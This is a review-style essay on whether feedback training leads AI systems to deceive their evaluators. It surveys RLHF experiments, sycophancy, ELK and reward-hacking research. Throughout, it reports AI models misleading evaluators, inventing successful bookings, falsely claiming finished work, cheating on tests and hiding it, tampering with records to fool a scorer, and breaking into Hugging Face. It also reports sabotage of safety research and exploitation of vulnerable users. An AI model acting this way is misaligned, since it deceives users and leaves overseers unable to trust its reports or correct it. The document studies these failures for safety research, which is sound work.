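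A similar design could reward AI evaluators for accuracy and recheck some of their judgments at random. But the engineering teams could find out the truth by sampling the same chimney again. Developers would need an equally reliable check, even if they could use it on only a small share of results.

Many of the other frauds also came to light through a second measurement that the cheaters had not prepared for, such as the retest in Chicago, the emissions study of Volkswagen's cars and the surveys of English patients. Bevan and Hood recommend making unexpected checks routine by auditing the data, keeping some details of the assessment unpredictable and sending inspectors in person. Jacob and Levitt think that standard safeguards, such as those used for American college admissions tests, could greatly reduce cheating by teachers at fairly low cost.

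A check can stop working once people know how it operates. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical analysis of past deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold for suspicion, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. Developers face a similar problem if they test a deception detector on models whose training didn't reward evading it, then use the detector in training.

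### How far the comparison holds for AI

Evidence from organizations shows that pressure to do well on a measure can produce deception without extraordinary intelligence or any plan to take over the world. But the rates of deception vary too much to predict how often AI systems will deceive. Serious cheating turned up in about one in twenty Chicago classrooms, while the old audit system in Gujarat was largely corrupt. The people involved also had motives that an AI system may lack, such as keeping a job or selling shares at a good price.

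Conscience can keep people honest even when a measure rewards deception, which is one reason to expect AI systems to behave worse than people under the same pressure. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice reported failures in its own heart and lung transplant program, then suspended the program before the government could intervene. Reinforcement learning on evaluators' judgments doesn't reinforce that kind of honesty unless the evaluators happen to reward it. Language models learn from human writing before this stage, however, and may pick up honest habits that survive it. Finding out how well those habits survive strong optimization requires experiments on models, because evidence about teachers and hospital managers can't settle the question.

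People also have colleagues who may expose them. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely complete a visit without a useful tip from staff. Even so, insiders often keep what they know within the organization. Auditors found that nine English trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists. Four of the trusts had identified the problem themselves, but the other five cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. A single AI system doing the work of a whole department would remove many potential informants. Developers could try to replace them with other AI systems, though copies of the same model might share the same faults.

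The most important difference between people and AI training may be how much each can search for ways to score well. A teacher who alters answer sheets has little chance to practice and may leave an obvious block of identical answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can try a task many thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If evaluators penalize the crude frauds they catch, training may favor subtler ones, like the scattered changes that Jacob and Levitt's method usually missed. A teacher, though, can think of a fraud and carry it out at the first attempt, while a simple policy has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. Language models fall in between, because they are trained on human writing, which contains many descriptions of fraud.

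Developers have powers over a model that no regulator has over people. They can save the model, run it repeatedly in the same situation and change one detail at a time to see whether its behavior depends on who is watching. They can also examine its internal workings without its consent. If they find a fault, they can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas Chicago had to investigate its teachers one by one. How long people have kept up deceptions is therefore a poor guide to how long one could last in a system that developers examine closely.

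Volkswagen put the same deceptive software in nearly half a million vehicles, so evidence from a few of them was enough to cast doubt on the rest. But investigators had to measure the cars in ordinary use, where the software would not detect a test. Developers who want to catch a model that recognizes tests also have to examine it in ordinary use, or make their tests so realistic that the model can't distinguish them from it.

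## Have AI systems trained on feedback learned to mislead their evaluators?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed people models' work from before and after training on human feedback (RLHF), without revealing which was which, to test whether the training made mistakes harder to catch. They concluded that RLHF had made the models more convincing but no better at the task. Other researchers later looked at the code and found that one part of the experiment had given the model almost no chance to do the task honestly.

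### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers could check the results of both tasks, because several readers with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

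The models had about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that stood in for a human evaluator. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained to predict people's judgments of answers to similar questions and the other to predict users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

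Human evaluators then judged the results. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could read the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
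|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The study's best-known figures, 24.1 percent for reading and 18.3 percent for programming, are the percentage-point increases in the bottom row. The share of correct answers barely changed. In programming, approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

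The evaluators used the full three minutes on both versions' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained reading models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for one side. One model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

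The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. On one problem, its faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but its clearer code let the evaluator find the mistake easily.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true result, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people approved increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect. The comparison is weaker for the reading task, because rewarding only correct answers did not train the model to argue well, and its explanations were generally unconvincing.

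The team then tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Their detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs. One possible reason is that the RLHF model did not represent its programs as wrong. It could still deceive people in the reward-based sense, since training had favored code whose faults they would miss.

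### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found two serious problems with the reading task. One was that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage itself, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

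The model being trained did not receive much of each passage either, because the software cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86 to 88 percent of the examples as insufficient. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time and to argue for it whatever the question was.

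They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, they removed it again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full passage. But reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return, so the newer model or one of the other changes was apparently enough to remove it. Their results therefore don't fully support their statement that the original reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information.

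Their definition is also narrower than what Wen and colleagues measured. A model's accuracy could stay the same while its wrong answers became more persuasive, and only a study with human evaluators would show this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot.

They did not retrain the programming model either, but they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Even so, the programming result is less open to doubt than the reading result. Most problem descriptions were complete, and a reward based on two easy tests did little to train the model to pass the other thirty or so. The main weakness of the programming result is that the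 reward came from a rule designed to resemble hurried evaluators rather than from people's judgments.

The original authors replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text against every answer, and that the human judges in an earlier study had also worked without the full story. They added that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may also have to shorten texts. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned the restrictions. Its appendix does list what the reward models received, and the passage is not among the inputs, but a reader could easily miss this.

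In the reading experiment, a model that could not read the text it was answering questions about learned to produce persuasive falsehoods, which also misled people who had the passage in front of them. A developer who noticed that a model could not read the text would fix the problem, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence of what happens when it is nearly impossible to succeed honestly and the evaluator cannot tell truth from plausibility, as in Dragan's example of the full restaurant.

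Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say it has also happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' ratings. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when paid evaluators supply the feedback.

### Finding the users who can be fooled

Carroll had already helped lead an experiment on learning from users' ratings, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test situations. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The team trained it toward the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated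 ones, then repeated the process.

In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had not yet tried, or questioned whether they should make the trip. This setting is very close to the restaurant example, and Dragan co-wrote the study.

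In other settings the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the dangers of something a user was considering. Only some of this is deception. Leaving out the dangers may well give a user a false belief about them, but a user who asks for approval of a bad plan and gets it may not have been misled about anything.

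In conversations that resembled therapy, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users from their background information and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. It learned to do this even when their descriptions did not mention that they were gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

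An evaluator who checked a random sample of the AI system's conversations would mostly have seen good advice. This helps explain how a fault might escape correction, as premise 5 of the argument requires, even when the behavior would look bad to anyone who saw it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed examples from safety training into the data. Even when these made up as much as 75 percent of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but they did improve the model's scores on the standard tests.
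- They had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the reviewer often failed to recognize as harmful.

The second outcome is a small example of what Cotra predicted about penalties, since removing the deception that a checker could detect led to deception that it missed. Training could have favored talking users out of a booking simply because this avoided bad ratings and passed the filter, so the result does not show that the model understood the checker.

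When the team asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Although the training had not involved any written reasoning, it had changed how the model justified its actions as well as what it did. Williams and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

Feedback training clearly caused the behavior in this experiment. The model rarely behaved this way beforehand, and similar training had the same effect on another family of models, Google's Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful replies to earn good ratings, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit such ratings once they exist. The harmful behavior appeared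 within a few rounds, although the model could find it only by sampling varied replies.

How often real users give such ratings is a separate question. Paid evaluators would also be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI released the excessively agreeable update to GPT-4o that Lambert describes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. This kind of behavior is usually called sycophancy.

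The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The GPT‑4o update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

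Feedback training is therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, and memory of past conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI does not describe training the same model without the new reward, a comparison that would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release had some of the same weaknesses as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained on users' approval. OpenAI's other behavioral tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

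Sycophancy is not always deceptive, since people can enjoy flattery without believing it. The update deceived users in the relevant sense if its praise convinced them that a bad idea was good and they rewarded the praise for that reason. OpenAI's accounts give no estimate of how often this happened. They do show that a reward and a test can fail together when both depend on approval, and that a company can discover and reverse such a failure within days if the behavior is obvious enough.

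### False reports of finished work

AI agents often finish a long task by reporting what they did. A user who reads only the report can reward a false claim of success as readily as a true one. Developers now measure some kinds of false reporting and publish the results in documents called system cards.

Two summaries of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview give rates for that model and its predecessors. *Honesty & Hallucinations* covers prompts that call for a tool the model does not have. Earlier models often invented a command and its result, as though they had queried a real database. *Section 4a* covers cheating on computer-use tasks. Digital Applied (2026) reports the rate of dishonest code summaries from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

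| Behavior | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing information when a tool is missing | 74.0% (Opus 4.6) | 15.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| Cheating on computer tasks despite instructions not to | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| Summarizing code dishonestly | 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 4.6% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card) |

These improvements are large, and the first is hard to explain as better concealment, because the developer knows the tool does not exist. But the rates depend on which prompts Anthropic chose, so they do not measure how often users receive false reports in everyday work.

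*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task.

Training on evaluators' judgments could cause such false reports, because an evaluator who does not look closely may prefer a confident result to an admission of failure. But a model could also learn to make them by imitation. Most written examples of a database query are followed by a result, so a model that has learned to continue such text may supply one even when no database is connected. System cards compare finished models that differ in many ways, so these figures cannot separate the two causes. Researchers could test this well by training copies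 of the same model with and without rewards from evaluators who see only the final report, then comparing how often each copy makes false claims.

The falling rates count against any prediction that more capable models must report less honestly. They are still consistent with the claim that deception arises by default, since developers can work to prevent it. The improvement may also be smaller where nobody can check the models' reports.

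### Cheating on tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking abilities by asking them to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following rules about how they may do it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined broke the rules in some of its attempts, though no one had told the models to cheat. Some looked up solutions on the internet or attacked systems outside the test.

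The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them about it afterward. They described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

AISI reviews its test records by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results. It counted cheating attempts with another language model, which can miss some, so the real rates may be higher.

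More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. Feedback training could be responsible, since a reward for finding the hidden string would reinforce any method that found it. But the models' training differed in many respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. It also covers attempts to cheat, most of which would not necessarily have given anyone a false belief about the result.

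OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on a broader range of misbehavior. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable, and that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested.

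OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, the drop in flags could overstate how much Astra's behavior improved. But Astra was better at respecting security limits and staying within its authorized scope in OpenAI's other tests, so better behavior probably explains at least some of the drop.

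### Making failure look like success

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in bears on deception because the agents were trying to make failed work pass a test. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the records, including Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on hacking exercises but found a way to communicate.

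OpenAI had given many of the agents exercises that, by mistake, were impossible to solve. They soon discovered how to produce the answers without doing the exercises. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they spent much of their joint effort making those answers look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

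The agents had limited success in tampering with their records. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all small. The agents did not find a way to erase evidence from the records. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, and in the cases the investigators saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

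The case resembles what the argument predicts in two ways. Honest success was impossible, which is when the pressure to fake a result should be greatest. The agents also adapted their plans to what they thought the evaluator could see, which the robot hand probably could not do. They were mistaken about the scorer, so they were not exploiting a weakness they had found by trial and error in that test.

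This does not establish that feedback training caused the behavior. The main model involved was an internal one that the investigators call "highly persistent," and a model that has learned to be persistent may keep looking for ways to finish an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues also report that many agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Training that rewards passing scores could still have produced both the persistence and the attempts to fool the scorer. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, but the investigators did not study that period, so they could not determine whether training had rewarded this kind of cheating.

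## Could a model learn to be honest from imperfect feedback?

Most evaluators judge easy cases correctly, so most of the reports they reward are true. A model trained on their judgments might therefore learn to be honest in general, even where nobody can check. This possibility is consistent with premise 4 of the argument, that training reinforces whatever earned high reward.

However, a model that had learned to say whatever its evaluators will believe would also give true reports on easy cases. Nobody could tell it from an honest model by its answers until both were given a case that fools the evaluators.

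### Two models with the same score

Christiano and colleagues explored this problem with the SmartVault, imagining that the model that predicts the vault's camera footage also had a part that answers questions, called the reporter. The reporter can use any information the model has computed about events in the vault. People train it on situations they fully understand, perhaps by letting a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

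An honest reporter translates the prediction model's conclusions into human terms. An evaluation simulator uses the footage and the vault's actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond safe? | Evaluation simulator: is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
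| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief alters the camera, then takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

People would mislabel the hidden theft, so they leave such cases out of the training. Both models get a perfect score on the rest.

Christiano and colleagues give reasons to expect either the honest reporter or the simulator. If the prediction model already represents the theft, the honest reporter only has to look it up, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene. The honest reporter may also be simpler, since a dictionary from one set of concepts to another can be much shorter than a full description of how people think. Developers could strengthen both advantages by penalizing computation or complexity.

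Both advantages could disappear in a more capable system. Suppose the prediction model represents the world as physical fields, and someone asks how many people are in the room. An honest reporter has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into objects and objects into people. Human reasoning stays the same size however large the prediction model grows, so simulating a person could eventually become simpler than doing this translation.

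Labeling errors favor the simulator more directly. If a person labels a theft as safe, the simulator reproduces the label, while the honest reporter loses reward for reporting the theft.

The advantage of reuse is less clear with language models. Predicting human writing requires knowing both the facts and what people believe, so a simulator could reuse existing computation too. Christiano and colleagues worried that it would become increasingly unclear whether such models use words to express their own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

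### Attempts to favor the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would produce an honest reporter in every case they could imagine. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails.

One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened, so the training answers would be right even where an observer would be wrong. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would lose reward. But a reporter could simulate an ideally careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would do as well as the honest one in training and still miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands.

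Another proposal was to reward reporters for answering early in the prediction model's calculations. The model may establish that a theft occurs before it works out whether later footage will reveal it, which should favor an honest reporter. But suppose a thief first alters the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though whether it will be stolen is still undecided, so a reporter that predicts what people will believe can answer sooner than an honest one.

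In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One proposal involves a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so an honest reporter describes them in almost the same way, while a simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe." Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed.

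The center's counterexample was a prediction model that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes such a record but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

These counterexamples only have to be possible, so they show that a method could fail in some cases, but not how often it would fail in practice. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that there is a method that works even in the worst case.

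### What the impossibility theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. In its model, an answer is honest if it is the one the AI system considers most likely to be true. So a football referee who repeats a reliable linesman's rare mistake is honest, although the call is wrong. The evaluator also makes a best guess about the truth, and the system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't.

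By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether programs are correct, trained on a human engineer's verdicts. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer misses a certain kind of timing bug 90 percent of the time. A model that recognizes the bug will be rewarded 90 percent of the time if it falsely calls the program correct, and 10 percent of the time if it calls it faulty.

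On a yes-or-no question, lying earns more reward than honesty only if the model can recognize a kind of case that the evaluator gets wrong more often than right. If the engineer missed the timing bug 40 percent of the time, an honest answer would still be rewarded 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a dishonest one. If the engineer's errors fell at random on one verdict in ten, honest answers would be rewarded 90 percent of the time and no other policy could do better, though random errors do slow learning.

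A possible real example comes from the training of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that the model knew the published answer to a problem was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward that answer anyway. It reasoned, correctly, that the honest answer would receive less reward.

The theorem covers only systems that earn the highest possible reward. If one training program in 1,000 contains the timing bug, a model that is always honest earns 0.08 percent less than the maximum (0.8 × 0.001). The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that model, but a real training run might never correct such a small shortfall.

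The theorem also does not determine how far the dishonesty extends. In its detailed form, it covers only situations that occur in training. A model that lied about timing bugs but was honest about everything else would also earn the top reward in training, and it might remain honest about other faults that engineers miss.

Theorem 5.2 deals with perfect training feedback. Suppose every verdict in the training data is right, but the engineer would misjudge some subtle programs that the model meets later. The proof then goes as follows:

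1. In training the engineer is always right, so a policy of telling the truth and a policy of agreeing with the engineer earn the same reward.
2. On the subtle programs the engineer is wrong, so the two policies give different answers.
3. A model that aims to agree with the engineer therefore does perfectly in training and gives false answers later.
4. If training is indifferent between models that do equally well, it may produce this one.

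Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem's conclusion is therefore close to its assumption, because developers who can't tell which model they will get can't be certain of getting the honest one. Indifferent training may also produce an honest model. The theorem assigns no probability to either outcome, but deception is the default only if training should be expected to produce the dishonest model.

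The model also assumes that people and AI systems share concepts, which leaves out the difficulty of translating from fields to people. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the system's answers affect only its reward, so it doesn't cover sensor tampering, which changes what the evaluator sees.

### Is training really indifferent?

Training strengthens whatever a model was already doing when it succeeded. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that a system trained with rewards need not come to pursue reward. If a robot earns a reward for putting trash in a bin, it was probably processing information about trash and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens that processing. The reward strengthens a pursuit of reward only if the robot already represented the reward and acted on it.

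The same reasoning applies to honesty. If a language model answers easy questions by recalling facts, training strengthens that recall. Training strengthens simulating the evaluator's judgment only if the model was already doing that.

This argument favors whatever the model was doing at the time, which could be something other than honesty or simulation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. A model could likewise learn to sound like a careful expert, which coincides with telling the truth on easy questions but may not on hard ones.

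The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports the idea that starting tendencies matter. It compares a language model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, with its behavior after subsequent reinforcement learning. How common a behavior was at the start and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives together predicted how common it would become. Reinforcement learning could still change a behavior's frequency dramatically.

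The report derives a simple equation for how fast the reward R rises:

dR/dt = κη × σ_R.

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards across attempts at the same task, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The Beam team fitted the constant on a single run, then compared the equation's predictions with the gains in 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79.

If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, σ_R is zero and training has nothing to select. Under the perfect feedback of Theorem 5.2, an honest answer and a simulated one always earn the same reward, so selection alone would not change their starting proportions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasizes the starting point, describing "rich-get-richer dynamics" in which early tendencies shape what training later reinforces.

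Training can also spread traits that the reward doesn't target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track natural selection. The equation's simplest form gives the change in a trait's average level each round as the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose the reward doesn't target confidence, but the half of a model's answers that sound confident succeed 60 percent of the time and the rest 40 percent. The covariance is 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so one round of selection in proportion to success raises the share of confident answers by 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent.

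Honesty could spread in the same way wherever honest answers succeed more often, but it would become less common wherever evaluators prefer false answers, even if the developers never meant to reward them.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

Researchers can test these ideas by using deliberately weak evaluators and keeping the true answers to themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models (the students) on labels from much weaker ones (the teachers), mistakes included. A student that perfectly imitated its teacher would have done no better than the teacher, but most students did better, though not as well as students trained on correct labels. With a roughly GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers.

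This is evidence against the idea that models simply become evaluation simulators. Training rewarded the students for copying their teachers' mistakes, yet they kept much of what they had already learned. But students could start to copy the teacher's errors as training went on, and they gained much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for a very capable model to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

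In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues studied a different gap. They trained models on correctly answered easy questions, such as grade-school science, and tested them on harder ones, up to college level. The models often did nearly as well as models trained on hard questions. This result is encouraging about ability, but it doesn't show whether a model is an honest reporter or an evaluation simulator. The hard questions had known answers, so a model predicting what an expert would say would have scored as well as an honest one.

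More recently, researchers have trained models for honesty itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

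OpenAI got a broader result. It used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and the model also improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B showed more of the desired traits in subjects left out of training. It also became less likely to misbehave when asked to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

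Honesty can therefore generalize well beyond the training examples. But in these experiments someone could recognize a dishonest answer both in training and in the tests, so a model that had learned only to satisfy its evaluators would also have improved. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the faults they chose to study, which public benchmarks can measure, from problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where flawed human judgment might let errors through.

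### Cheating that spreads

If honesty can spread from a few examples, dishonesty may too. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat conversations, but some of the bad behavior persisted when it worked as an agent.

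If a model learns to lie only about timing bugs, each lie may also teach it something about what kind of system it is or what it should aim for. Højmark and colleagues interpret such results to mean that models come to treat the evaluator's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could limit the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the other bad behavior mostly did not appear. The technique probably works because a model that cheats with permission is following its instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience.

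The two versions of the model earned reward for the same tricks but generalized very differently, so what a model learns from a mistaken reward depends on what the rewarded behavior means in context. Developers can sometimes control that context, but they have to anticipate the kind of cheating they are permitting. Højmark and colleagues also note that inoculation can still lead to undesirable generalization.

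In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI tried rewarding honesty separately from success. After giving its main answer, the model writes a report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that has cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

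In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model usually confessed when it had misbehaved, and training modestly improved its honesty. The method removes one motive for lying, because confessing carries no penalty. But if the judge can't detect a shortcut, a confession that omits it may earn as much reward as one that mentions it. That is still better than ordinary feedback, which often rewards the false report more, because equal rewards allow the model's existing habits of honesty to survive.

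An honest confession could lose reward if the judge wrongly rejected it, perhaps because the judge found no sign of the fault the model described. Theorem 5.1 would then apply to the confession as well. A confession also can't reveal a mistake the model has not detected.

### Models that side with their evaluators

A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the evaluator rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed about their evaluators.

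The researchers wrote fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different authorities want. In one set, the automated evaluator that scores OpenAI's models prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the second set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, using about 9,000 documents per copy, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described what the authorities wanted but not how the model should respond. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents said the evaluator preferred, the model was following the evaluator's preferences over the users'.

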